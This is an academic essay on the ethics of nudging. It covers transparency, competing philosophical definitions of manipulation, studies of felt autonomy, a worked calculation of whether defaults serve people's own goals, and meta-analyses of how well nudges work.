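Standing consent works between partners because one of them can ask for the key back, which a citizen can't do with a government. Schmidt uses the term "alien control" for power over someone's life that the person doesn't control, which is much the same as the domination he and Engelen describe elsewhere. Critics fear that nudging gives governments this kind of power, because people can't control nudges they don't notice.

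Schmidt replies that citizens can control nudging indirectly if governments announce their nudges, explain the reasons for them, and have to answer to voters, courts and campaign groups before and after a nudge takes effect. He adds that if alien control is bad, leaving companies alone is also bad, because they already nudge people all the time, mostly without telling them or answering to them. Internet firms, for example, make lax privacy settings the default, and health clubs sell long contracts to people who overestimate how often they will exercise.

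A government could replace a company's nudge with its own, as when it requires plain cigarette packets with health warnings. It could counteract a nudge, for example by adding a red label to sugary food in healthy-looking packaging. It could also require companies to use better defaults, or watch them closely enough that they improve their defaults to avoid regulation. Schmidt expects these measures to make people better off. He also thinks they would be worth taking for their own sake, because fewer of people's choices would be subject to power they have no say in.

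The political scientist Henry Farrell makes the strongest objection, which Ivanković discusses. A bad law makes people angry, and they protest, campaign and sometimes disobey. People may not notice a bad nudge, and those who do can sidestep it, so they have little reason to organise against it. A government that nudges may therefore never face the protests that would keep it in check.

Schmidt can answer that most people don't have to notice, as long as journalists and campaign groups do. This is plausible for a national pension policy but less so for a form that a local office has quietly redesigned. Several of his remedies are also ordinary regulation, such as a law that nudges users by compelling companies to use strict privacy settings. His argument therefore supports regulating companies' nudges more strongly than it supports more nudging by governments.

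### Whether disclosed nudges still work

Bovens suspected that nudges "work best in the dark". If so, designers would have to choose between being open and being effective. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues tested this in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018). Participants could give some of their €10 fee to climate protection, and the default contribution was €8. The researchers told some participants that the default might influence them, told others its purpose, and told a third group both. Each main comparison involved 210 to 333 people.

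The default increased contributions, and none of the disclosures significantly changed its effect. Bruns and colleagues also found no sign that reactance, the resistance people show when they feel someone is threatening their freedom, made a difference. In an earlier version of the paper, they called the results of disclosing the default's influence "somewhat inconclusive".

Other experiments have mostly found the same. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviewed them and found only a few in which disclosure weakened a nudge. In one, disclosure reduced the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62 to 50 percent. In another, people choosing features for an imaginary apartment chose fewer luxury features when the nudge was disclosed, but no fewer environmentally friendly ones. In a third, disclosure weakened a nudge towards a riskier lottery. The last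 two results would fit with people using disclosure to resist nudges they don't support, but they are too few to establish a pattern.

Michaelsen also cautions that participants often didn't take in what the researchers disclosed. In several studies, only about half or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about it. In two others, about a third noticed that an option was already selected, and disclosure raised this only to almost 60 percent. Disclosure therefore left many participants no more aware of the nudge than before.

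Participants may also have read the disclosures as requests. The most common task, answering extra survey questions without pay, helped the researchers, and many participants depended on those researchers to approve their work. According to one message, going along with the default would guarantee that the researchers could achieve their objectives. An employee might respond differently to a message from her employer about her own savings.

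*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025), the most recent meta-analysis, combines 117 results from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants. In the results that measured behavior, disclosed nudges were slightly more effective than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). This difference is small by the usual conventions, and it isn't robust. Two methods of correcting for unpublished results produced estimates slightly below zero, while a third produced 0.40. In the studies that also had a group without any nudge, the effects of disclosed and covert nudges did not differ reliably.

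About 88 percent of the results concerned defaults, and only two of the studies took place outside a laboratory or an online survey. So the evidence suggests that disclosing a default doesn't weaken it much when little is at stake. We know far less about other nudges and about important decisions. Still, designers have little evidence that a default must be hidden to work.

However, a nudge that still works after it is disclosed may not respect people's autonomy. As Ivanković points out, people may go along with it because they agree with its aim, or because they can't resist it even when they know about it. Researchers can't tell which from an average effect, so they would have to disclose the nudge to people whose goals conflict with it and see whether they refuse.

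### A pension letter and a subscription

Suppose an employer writes to new staff a month before their first payday. The letter explains that 3 percent of their pay will go into a pension, that this is the default because many people mean to save but put it off, and that anyone who replies "Leave me out" will stay out. This is token transparency because the letter discloses both the nudge and its purpose. Staff don't need to consult a register or know any psychology, and the only formal step required to refuse is a one-line reply.

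The letter's main weakness is that people may not read it or act on it. Some will throw it away unopened, so the employer should repeat the offer with the first payslip, when the missing 3 percent is visible. The employer could also mention who might be better off staying out, such as people with high-interest debts. Since the employer can't know everyone's goals, this would help those for whom Mills's first condition fails. It would also make it more reasonable to treat the default as advice, because the advice would fit more of the people receiving it.

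Employees who read the letter and don't reply have given something like standing consent, provided they can still opt out later. Those who never read it have not consented, and the employer is guessing that they would. The employer could justify the arrangement to almost anyone who asked, which is roughly what Kiener's test requires. Schmidt's worry about control remains because staff don't elect their employer, but a trade union or staff council could have a say in the default rate.

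Suppose a company offers a free month of online fitness classes. Customers sign up in two minutes, and the subscription then renews every year at full price unless they phone during office hours to cancel. The renewal is in the terms and conditions, so the company has disclosed it in a sense. But *Transparent by choice* (2022), an article on digital defaults, describes current online practice as swamping people with convoluted legal information, and few customers will remember a clause like this a year later. They gave prior consent to the contract, but the company has made it hard to withdraw.

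Automatic renewal and the phone call required to cancel should be judged separately. Automatic renewal is a nudge, and a customer who uses the classes every week may be glad of it for the same reason that Edna was glad of her pension. Requiring a phone call isn't a nudge, because a nudge has to be easy to avoid. It fails Mills's second condition outright. It also fails his publicity condition and Kiener's test, because the company can tell customers that renewal saves them trouble but has no such explanation for making them phone. Schmidt notes that a company may describe automatic renewal as convenient when it is counting on inertia to increase its profit. A cancellation process that is much harder than signing up is good evidence of this.

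The company could fix most of this without giving up automatic renewal. It could let customers cancel online as easily as they joined, and email them a week before each payment with the price and a link to cancel. Some would still pay for classes they never attend, because they ignore the email or plan to start exercising next month. When someone hasn't taken a class for six months, the company can see this in its records and could stop charging them until they return. Few companies would do this voluntarily, so Schmidt's case for regulating private nudges is strongest in situations like this one.

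## Telling a nudge from manipulation

Some ways of influencing people seem wrong even though they make refusing easy, such as a website that shows a countdown for a discount that is actually permanent. People call this manipulation, which is wrongful influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion. Philosophers disagree about what makes it wrongful, and so about which nudges are manipulative.

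A critic who calls a nudge manipulative should be able to say what is wrong with it. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) cites Allen Wood's argument that "manipulative" should describe facts that could justify condemning an influence, rather than express the condemnation itself. Most philosophers therefore look for a feature of the influence that explains why it is wrong in the cases where it is wrong.

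### Five cases

Five examples help to compare the features they have proposed.

- **Pension:** An employer enrols new staff in a pension by default, and writes to tell them why and how to leave.
- **Dinner:** In Enoch's example, a man knows that his partner is more agreeable after a good meal, so he only brings up holidays then.
- **Warning:** A cigarette packet carries a picture of a diseased lung. The smoker who sees it already knows that smoking causes disease.
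- **Timer:** A website tells a shopper that a discount ends in ten minutes. It doesn't, and the clock restarts for the next visitor.
- **Flattery:** An operator on a phone line that charges by the minute tells a lonely caller how perceptive he is, so that he will stay on the line.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

One account of manipulation, that it bypasses a person's reasoning, fits very few of the things people call manipulation. It fits subliminal advertising as people commonly imagine it, where a message too brief to notice makes viewers want a Coke. But a teenager who nags his parents for a phone relies on their reasoning, because he expects them to conclude that buying it will bring some peace.

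Joseph Raz's definition is looser. He wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". If every non-rational influence perverts a decision, this definition covers far too much. People dress up for job interviews, and nobody thinks they are manipulating the interviewer, even though one smart outfit is little evidence of what they are like at work. If we count some appeals to emotion as rational, we still have to decide which ones, and that is close to the question we started with.

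Wilkinson, a political philosopher writing for an LSE blog, narrows the idea of manipulation by requiring an intention to control someone's beliefs and actions "in some underhand way". His clearest example is a government that gives job-seekers bogus psychometric tests to boost their resilience. He doesn't think the technique alone settles whether a nudge is manipulative. When his water bill showed that his household used more than the average family, he looked for a leak and fixed it, but another customer might simply have conformed to the norm. The weak point of his definition is the word "underhand", which he leaves undefined and which doesn't fit the nagging teenager at all.

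Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery. On his account, beliefs, desires and emotions have standards. A belief should be true, an emotion should fit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and groundless jealousy. The account also covers a doctor who makes a patient dwell on one risk and neglect another, even if everything the doctor says is true.

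Defenders of the trickery account disagree about whose standards count. Suppose a man wrongly believes that one slice of cake could kill his friend, and he frightens her out of eating it. Her fear is excessive, but he thinks it fits the danger, so he has manipulated her only if the standard is objective.

Emotional blackmail is a harder problem for the view that manipulation is trickery. If someone truthfully says that he will end a friendship unless he gets his way, he hasn't tricked anyone. Some philosophers therefore describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. This account can't explain Iago's manipulation of Othello, though, and most of its defenders claim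 only that some manipulation is pressure.

Joining the two accounts with an "or" would cover more cases but wouldn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle suggested in 2025 that both induce mistakes, because pressure works by making people give in against their better judgement. Some patients may be making a mistake when they give in to the doctor, but a patient who has to see him for years could reasonably decide to take the drug for the sake of a good relationship.

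### Hidden, unreflective and careless influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. One of their examples is a bank that aims adverts for high-interest loans at people who are desperate for money. The borrower sees an ordinary advert and doesn't know why it appeared that day. The definition explains why people feel tricked when they discover this kind of influence. Nutrition labels aren't manipulative under this definition, but Susser and colleagues think that putting healthy food at eye level plausibly is.

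The main counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden are open attempts at manipulation. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) repeats one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. His tactic is obvious, but Janice feels so guilty that she cancels. Susser and colleagues reply that people who manipulate openly have usually tried to hide what they are doing and failed, and that once we know about an influence we can take account of it. That is often true, but knowing what her father is doing doesn't seem to help Janice.

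Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, whether an act counts as manipulation depends on whether the target notices it. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and she sees through it. On this view he did not manipulate her, although he did exactly what he would have done to a less alert customer. This objection is less damaging than Janice's case, because Susser and colleagues say that attempted covertness matters most. They can say the salesman tried to manipulate the buyer and failed.

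In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2016) focuses on reflection instead of secrecy, and calls an influence manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to people's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". This test works well for Thomas, the patient whose doctor can get either answer by stressing one set of risks, because he needs both sets to think properly about the operation. It works less well for an airline that plays soft music to calm boarding passengers, who have nothing to deliberate about. Barnhill (2016) also objects that people can manipulate responses that are properly non-deliberative. Someone who fakes tears to get a friend's sympathy is manipulating her, but we wouldn't want the friend to deliberate before comforting a person who was crying.

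Anyone applying the word "sufficiently" in this definition has to decide how much reflection a choice deserves. In a 2025 book, Sunstein doubts that a precise definition could capture the everyday concept of manipulation, but he thinks an approximate one is enough for a legal right against its worst forms.

Klenk's own account is the most exact. One person (M) aims to manipulate another (S) if and only if:

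- M aims for S to do, think or feel something by means of some method; and
- M disregards whether that method reveals to S any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk calls manipulation "careless influence", meaning that the manipulator is careless about his method. A salesman may be sure that a car suits his customer and still manipulate her if he doesn't care whether his pitch shows her why it does.

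The account applies to cases where nothing is hidden. Klenk's example is Zaire, who works in online marketing and sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had no plans for children and knows exactly how the targeting works, but she begins to have doubts. The advertisers want her to buy, and they don't care whether their adverts show her any reason to have a child.

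Careless influence is very common, which is a problem for Klenk's definition. Klenk accepts that parents manipulate small children, and that choice architects who pick whatever works best are manipulative too. Read literally, the definition also covers Thaler taking the cashew nuts away from his guests, since Thaler presumably didn't do it to show them their reasons for stopping. Klenk can say that these people did nothing wrong, because he thinks manipulation is often permissible. But then a designer who learns that a nudge is manipulative still knows rather little about whether to use it.

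### The accounts applied to the five cases

These verdicts follow from the definitions, and some are open to argument.

| Account | Pension | Dinner | Warning | Timer | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Only for staff who never think about it | No | No | No | No |
| Non-rational influence | Partly, where it works through inertia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Underhand control | No, if the employer is content for people to leave | Yes, if he wants to control her answer | No | Yes | Yes, if the operator hides her motive |
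| Trickery | No, if the rate is reasonable advice | Unclear | No, if the fear fits the risk | Yes | Yes, if she exaggerates |
| Pressure | No | No | A little | Yes, through false urgency | No |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, if his partner doesn't know why he waits | No | Yes | Yes, unless the caller sees its purpose |
| Too little reflection | No, if the letter prompts thought | Probably | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
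| Careless influence | Depends on why the employer chose it | Depends on why he waits | Depends on why officials chose the picture | Yes | Yes |

The timer is manipulative on every account except the strictest, which requires manipulation to bypass a person's reasoning. The website hasn't bypassed the shopper's reasoning, because she reasons well from a false premise. This is a good reason to reject bypassing as a complete definition of manipulation. The announced pension default is the easiest to defend, although an employer who would use any method that raised enrolment is careless in Klenk's sense.

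The dinner case is harder to judge. The man may be waiting because tired, hungry people tend to dismiss ideas and he wants her to give his a fair hearing, or because he is counting on her to agree to anything after dessert. Her mood is the same either way, so telling the two cases apart requires considering his attitude. Under Kiener's test, a rough check is whether he could justify the wait to her.

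He has to raise the subject at some time, but that doesn't excuse his choice of when. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a passenger on a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a job rival out the door just before it closes.

Enoch suggests that the broken connection he finds in nudges may also explain how manipulation undermines autonomy. If so, that broken connection can't be what distinguishes manipulation from nudging.

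The trickery account handles the cigarette warning best. A smoker can know the death rate without feeling that it has anything to do with him. If the picture brings his fear into line with the danger, it improves his judgement, even though it tells him nothing new. A picture of a very rare disease, presented as typical, would make his judgement worse. On Klenk's account, officials who tested fifty pictures and kept whichever one cut sales most would be manipulating smokers even if the picture were accurate. That may be a fair criticism of the officials, but it seems a poor reason to remove the picture from the packet.

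The idea that manipulation is trickery explains flattery less well. If the operator exaggerates how perceptive the caller is, she gives him a false belief. But suppose he really is perceptive, enjoys being told so, and knows that she earns more when he stays on the line. She neither tricks him nor hides anything, yet something still seems wrong. Being perceptive is no reason to pay for another half hour, and she doesn't care whether he has a reason. Klenk's account explains this best. Sunstein raises a similar worry about technology in the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), where he warns that people can be manipulated into spending "hours and hours and hours" on social media.

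### Hansen and Jespersen's four types

Hansen and Jespersen designed their classification in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* for policymakers. It separates nudges that work only on automatic behaviour from those that also engage reflective thinking, and transparent nudges from non-transparent ones. A nudge is transparent if people could reasonably be expected to work out, from the nudge itself, what it is for and how it works.

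| | Transparent | Not transparent |
|---|---|---|
| **Automatic behaviour** | Fake speed bumps painted on a road: acceptable if officials can defend them publicly and people can easily complain | Road stripes that make drivers feel they are speeding up: acceptable only if officials actively disclose them and have democratic support |
| **Reflective thinking** | Disturbing pictures on cigarette packets: acceptable | One-sided framing of medical risks: generally unacceptable unless the person consents to that particular nudge |

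The fake speed bumps were part of a trial in Philadelphia, where average speeds fell from 38 to 23 miles per hour within a month. Hansen and Jespersen hold the planners responsible for side effects too, such as drivers learning to ignore real speed bumps.

They judge the bottom right-hand type most harshly because it assigns responsibility to the wrong person. A patient who chooses after hearing a slanted account of the risks appears to have made her own decision and is held responsible for it, although her doctor largely produced it. This argument is strong, and it is clearer here than in any of the definitions of manipulation.

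The classification is less reliable as a test of manipulation, partly because the same nudge can work differently on different people. In *Nudging for Liberals*, Moles (2015) describes miniature football goals placed in urinals to improve men's aim. One man aims better without thinking about it, while another aims at the goal because it is fun. Hansen and Jespersen would have to put the goal in two categories, and they admit that some nudges move between categories. Moles also points out that the psychological theory behind the distinction, which divides the mind into an automatic system and a reflective one, is controversial.

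The classification also doesn't account for whether a claim is true. Hansen and Jespersen list subtle hints of scarcity as manipulation of choice, which is where the false timer belongs. But a classification based on what the customer can see can't distinguish a website that truthfully reports two remaining seats from one that invents the number, even though only the second deceives her.

Hansen and Jespersen use transparency as the test, so they also fail to rule out open manipulation, such as that by Janice's father. They are milder about hidden nudges that affect "only" automatic behaviour, but a default that someone never thinks about may shape her retirement more than a slanted sentence she considers for a minute.

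### Good intentions and good outcomes

In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, Sunstein recommends separating what manipulation is from what is wrong with it and when it might be justified anyway. This helps in assessing well-meaning nudgers, who may think that helping people excuses any method. Wilkinson argues that the ethical problem lies in how manipulation works. Someone can manipulate people for their own good, or even into doing what they would have done anyway.

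The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a woman, Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Her friend Irving manipulates her into staying away. He probably does the right thing, and he may help her act on her own decision. But if honest persuasion would work equally well, he should use it instead. Philosophers call manipulation of this kind pro tanto wrong, meaning that there is a moral objection to it that other considerations can outweigh. According to Massimo Renzo, the objection is that Irving still imposes an end of his own, namely that Tonya achieve hers.

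Others think the objection can disappear completely. Wilkinson sees nothing wrong with manipulation that the person agrees to. He took eight years to join a pension and would have been glad of an opt-out one. Where people haven't agreed, he would allow a very small amount of manipulation, such as lines on a road that make drivers slow down, if the benefit is large enough. Nys and Engelen (2017), in *Judging Nudging*, argue that even manipulative nudges can be justified, for instance when they preserve people's autonomy.

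Wanting to help someone doesn't make a manipulative method acceptable, but wanting her to decide for herself can change which method one uses. An employer who enrolls his staff in a savings plan by default may care deeply about their retirement and still be annoyed when anyone opts out. If he also wanted the decision to be theirs, he would tell them who might be better off outside the plan. On Wilkinson's and Klenk's accounts, the same default could then stop being manipulative.

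Sunstein objects to manipulation partly because manipulated choices may serve the manipulator instead of the person choosing. If a choice turns out well for that person, this objection doesn't apply, but his objection that manipulation fails to respect people's autonomy and dignity still does.

Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation has much to do with autonomy. She argues that people who are manipulated still make their own choices, and that much manipulation is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers need evidence that manipulative technology reduces autonomy. They are right to ask for evidence, but a shopper who believes a false countdown timer is less able to pursue her own goals than one who knows the truth, and that is a loss of autonomy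 in at least one ordinary sense.

### Manipulation without intention

Most of the definitions mention an aim or an attempt, which raises a problem when nobody intended the influence. People's motives can be unclear even to themselves. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks pay her too little attention. Joan never consciously intends the gifts to make them feel guilty, but they do, and it is natural to call her behaviour manipulative. For Marcia Baron, therefore, someone can be manipulative without planning to mislead. It is enough that she wants to get her way and is reckless about how she does it, whether or not she realises this.

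Automated systems make the problem more acute. Suppose the phone company uses software to write its operators' lines. The software tests thousands of phrases, keeps those that lengthen calls, and ends up with flattery. Nobody at the company chose flattery, and the operators just read what is on the screen, but the caller hears the same words and pays the same bill as if someone had chosen it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses, including dropping the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keeping it and saying that the software doesn't manipulate anyone. Some philosophers compromise by saying that technology manipulates in a looser sense, or that its influence only resembles manipulation. Others look for a lack of concern about how the influence works, either in the system or in its designers.

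When someone has to be held responsible, it is most useful to trace the lack of concern to the designers. The company set its software to make calls longer and never checked how it did so, which is careless in much the way Klenk describes. This is clearer than asking whether the software itself disregards the caller's reasons, since it may not be able to consider reasons at all.

But careful designers may also produce a system that flatters people. They might test it thoroughly and still miss the problem, which leaves the caller no better off than if they had been careless. Klenk says that his definition covers manipulative action and doesn't explain what it is to be manipulated. Someone judging the system can therefore ask separately how the influence affects the caller's decision and who is to blame for it. If the influence undermines the decision, that is reason enough to change the system,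 even if nobody intended it. This will matter more as people use AI systems to influence others, and researchers already test language models for manipulative behaviour.

### Questions for a judge

None of these questions defines manipulation, and a bad answer to one of them may have a good explanation. Deception needs the strongest justification because it is wrong on nearly every account of manipulation.

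1. Does the influence give the person a false belief, or a fear, desire or focus of attention that doesn't fit the facts? (Noggle's trickery account)
2. Does it exploit a weakness in a way that she couldn't easily discover? (Susser and colleagues' hidden influence)
3. Does it leave her enough opportunity to think, given how much thought the decision deserves? (Sunstein's account)
4. Would the influencer have used the same method even if it showed her no reason to do what he wants? (Klenk's careless influence)
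5. Is he trying to control her decision, or would he accept it if she refused? (Wilkinson's account)
6. Would he make her pay for refusing with guilt, nagging or sulking? (the pressure account)

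## Measuring whether a nudge served the person's own goals

A nudge can lead people to do something they didn't want to do even if it involves no deception or pressure. An employer who announces a pension default honestly can't tell from the enrolment figures how many new members wanted to save and how many needed the cash. Asking people how free they felt when they chose can reveal more, as can asking them what they want before the nudge and comparing their answers with what they do.

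### Asking people how free they feel

Felt autonomy is how free and self-directed a person reports feeling about a choice. Much of psychologists' interest in it comes from self-determination theory, developed by Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and good relationships to do well. The theory also holds that people keep up a healthy habit more easily when they feel it is their own. A nudge that makes people feel pushed might therefore work once but put them off afterwards.

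*And How Would That Make You Feel?* (Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder, 2020) studied how people expect to feel about being nudged. The study asked 455 people to imagine renting a flat and choosing from 14 "green" amenities, each adding $2 to $10 to the monthly rent. One group saw every amenity ticked by default, another saw a plea to think of the environment, and a control group saw a plain list. After reading an explanation of the technique, participants rated four statements, such as "I feel that my choice is definitely an expression of myself", on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.36 with the default and 3.89 in each of the other two groups, which suggests that people minded the open plea much less than the default.

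A follow-up with 601 people used a more ordinary default, a single preselected tariff with 50 percent green electricity. Expected autonomy was again lower with the default (3.31) than in the control group (3.72). Telling people that most tenants chose the green tariff did not lower expected autonomy.

In a third study, of 750 people, Wachner and colleagues varied the explanation. When it included the statement that most people don't notice nudges, the default scored 3.22, against 3.65 for the control group. Without that statement it scored 3.48, which was not reliably different from the control group. The scores for the two explanations didn't reliably differ either, so the study is only weak evidence that people object specifically to secrecy.

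None of these participants had actually been nudged. *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings* (Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder, 2021) therefore used a choice that people could either imagine or make, which was whether to spend five more minutes on a longer version of an online survey without extra pay. Among 451 people who only imagined the choice, those who saw a nudge expected slightly less autonomy, but the difference could have been due to chance.

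In Study 2, 454 people made the choice. Preselecting the longer version raised agreement from 45 to 61 percent, and felt autonomy did not differ from the control group's. Study 3 compared imagined and real choices among 1,322 participants. People who imagined a default that came with an explanation expected less autonomy (3.69) than people who imagined a neutral question (3.90). People who actually faced the default reported no loss of autonomy, whether or not the researchers had explained it.

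This is only partly reassuring, because the stake was small, at five minutes of someone's time. In Study 3, the default also had no significant effect on what people chose (49 to 50 percent agreed with the default and 43 percent without it). It did have an effect among people who remembered that an option was already selected, and their felt autonomy was no lower. But this comparison wasn't randomized, so people who remembered may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

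A group average can also hide a loss of felt autonomy among the people a default influenced. In Study 2, the default changed the answers of about 16 people in every 100. If each of those 16 felt a full point less free on the five-point scale and nobody else felt different, the group average would fall by only 0.16, which is less than a study with about 150 people per group can reliably detect. The study can therefore rule out a large average loss of felt autonomy among everyone who saw the default, but not a considerable loss among the few whose answers it changed.

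### Why feeling free is weak evidence

A person who doesn't notice a nudge has no reason to feel less free because of it. This is partly why Wachner and colleagues expected no effect in Study 2. An unnoticed default could keep someone at a savings rate she would reject on reflection, and she would still give her choice the highest rating for self-expression. Mary, who is content with whichever health plan her employer puts her in, would do the same.

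Feelings also depend on who is nudging. Niker and colleagues describe experiments in which people read about everyday influences on a decision, such as a friend's suggestion or a notification from an app. They judged the same influence less improper when it came from a person or institution that shared their outlook, even after the researchers controlled for familiarity. It is often sensible to treat advice this way, but an employee who trusts her employer may feel quite free when accepting a default that the employer chose to save itself money.

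The error can run the other way too. If Edna learned exactly how automatic enrolment exploits people's inertia, she might feel a little less free about a pension she had wanted for years. A designer who cared only about her score on the questionnaire would have a reason to keep quiet. (Among people who made a real choice in Study 3, the explanation did not lower felt autonomy, so honesty may carry no such penalty.)

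Low autonomy scores are more useful than high ones. In both sets of studies, people who felt or expected more pressure also reported less autonomy and less satisfaction with the choice. If many employees say they felt pushed into a pension, the employer should find out why, but he learns little about whether they wanted one if nobody reports feeling pushed.

Self-determination theory also suggests looking at what people do later. In this theory, people internalise a behaviour when they come to endorse it as their own instead of doing it because of outside pressure. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, distinguishes internalisation from habit. A habit lasts while the surroundings that trigger it stay the same, but someone who endorses a behaviour tends to carry it into new settings. If an employee moves to a firm with no default and signs up for its pension, that is therefore better evidence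 that she endorses saving than if she had stayed in the same plan. But this test would miss Edna, who might fully endorse saving and still leave the next form in a drawer.

### Counting matches between goals and choices

A more direct measure is to ask people what they want, taking the usual care to establish it, and then check whether a nudge makes them more likely to do it. Suppose an employer asks 1,000 employees whether they want to save more this year, and 600 say yes and 400 say no. The invented figures below compare what these employees would do with and without a default that enrols them in a savings plan.

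| | Want to save (600) | Don't want to save (400) | Everyone (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save without the default | 300 | 40 | 340 |
| Save with the default | 500 | 140 | 640 |
| Choice matches goal without the default | 300 | 360 | 660 |
| Choice matches goal with the default | 500 | 260 | 760 |

The default raises the number of savers, the usual measure of success, by 300. Of those 300 people, 200 move towards their stated goal and 100 move away from it, so the number whose choice matches their goal rises by only 100, from 660 to 760.

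The same sum works for any nudge towards an option that some people want and others don't. Let w be the share of people who want the option, a the rise in take-up among them, and b the rise among everyone else. Then

Change in matches = w × a − (1 − w) × b

In the example, w is 0.6, a is 200/600 and b is 100/400, so the change is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, or 100 people in 1,000.

The result depends heavily on w. If the default had the same effect on each group but only 300 of the 1,000 employees wanted to save, it would move 100 people towards their goal and 175 away from it. The number of employees saving would still rise by 275, almost as much as before, but matches would fall by 75. With these values of a and b, the default does more harm than good once fewer than about 43 percent of employees want to save. An employer who copies a successful default from another firm therefore needs to know how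 many of their own staff want to save.

Counting matches instead of savers can also reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose the employer requires everyone to choose, and 480 of those who want to save do so, as do 30 of those who don't want to. That makes 510 savers, fewer than the 640 under the default. But 850 people have what they said they wanted, compared with 760 under the default.

Some evidence suggests that real nudges work better on people who already want the option. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites a 2022 review in which Denise de Ridder and two colleagues concluded that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted what it promotes, not on whether they were deciding automatically or deliberately. This is encouraging, but the same is true of the invented default, and a third of the people it moves still end up further from their goal. It moves two-thirds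 of the non-savers who wanted to save and only 28 percent of those who didn't. So besides showing that a nudge works better on people who want the option, the designer has to count the people it moves who don't want it.

An employer running such a test would ask people about their goals some weeks ahead, so that the question doesn't itself act as a reminder, and then assign the default at random. The employer should let people answer "I'm not sure" and report them separately, because a default can't match a goal they don't yet have. Comparing the groups would show only the net change. If the default annoyed 20 people into leaving and drew in 220 others, the employer would see a rise of 200.

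The count gives every match equal weight, but an employee paying 25 percent interest on a debt may lose far more from unwanted saving than a financially comfortable colleague gains from saving she wanted. The employer could ask employees how much each goal matters to them, or count people with high-interest debt separately.

Counting matches also measures only non-alienation, not sovereignty. An employer who forced exactly the right 600 people to save would get a perfect score, even though none of them had the final say.

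The survey experiments on felt autonomy can't show whether a nudge served people's own goals. Wachner and colleagues didn't ask participants beforehand whether they wanted to spend five more minutes on a questionnaire, and the extra answers would have served the researchers' goals anyway. Their default raised agreement by 16 points, but we can't tell how many people it helped do what they already wanted to do.

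### How much nudges change behaviour

A 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found that nudges had an average effect of d = 0.43. Here, d is the difference between the average outcomes of the nudged and unnudged groups, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) quotes a comparison of this effect with a treatment that raises people's IQ by six and a half points.

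Publication bias is a problem because researchers are more likely to write up striking results than disappointing ones, and journals are more likely to publish them. In a small study, only a large effect can reach statistical significance, so the effects reported in published small studies tend to be too large.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, using a method that combines several models of this bias. The average effect fell to 0.04, and the evidence for and against any average effect was almost evenly balanced. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the average was 0.11, with weak evidence that it was above zero. The evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults. For nudges that give information or help people follow through,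 it pointed towards no average effect. Effects varied in most categories, so some nudges may work even where the average is zero.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) challenges the near-zero average. In the data, 91 percent of the effects are positive. The correction for publication bias assumes that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average, which implies that many negative results went unpublished. But it's also possible that most nudges do almost nothing, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire. The data alone can't show which explanation is right, so this is a good objection to treating 0.04 as a finding about nudges in general.

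Replication Index then averages only the positive effects in the corrected models, getting 0.26 from the model Maier and colleagues used and 0.44 from another. These averages overstate what a designer can expect, because she doesn't know in advance whether her nudge's effect will be positive. If effects are widely spread around zero, the positive ones will average well above zero even if nudges backfire half the time.

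The same reanalysis shows how odd the pooled numbers can be. The largest effect in the data, d = 3.08, comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Many customers finished their plates and so got identical scores for how much of the main dish they ate, which shrank the standard deviation and inflated d. For calories in the whole meal, d was about 0.80. A bigger portion also may not count as a nudge.

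In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) largely avoided the problem of missing results by obtaining the records of every trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for government agencies. The 126 trials that suited the analysis covered more than 23 million people and mostly tested letters, emails and reminders. On average, a nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, from a base of about 17 percent. The average in 26 comparable trials from academic journals was 8.7 points.

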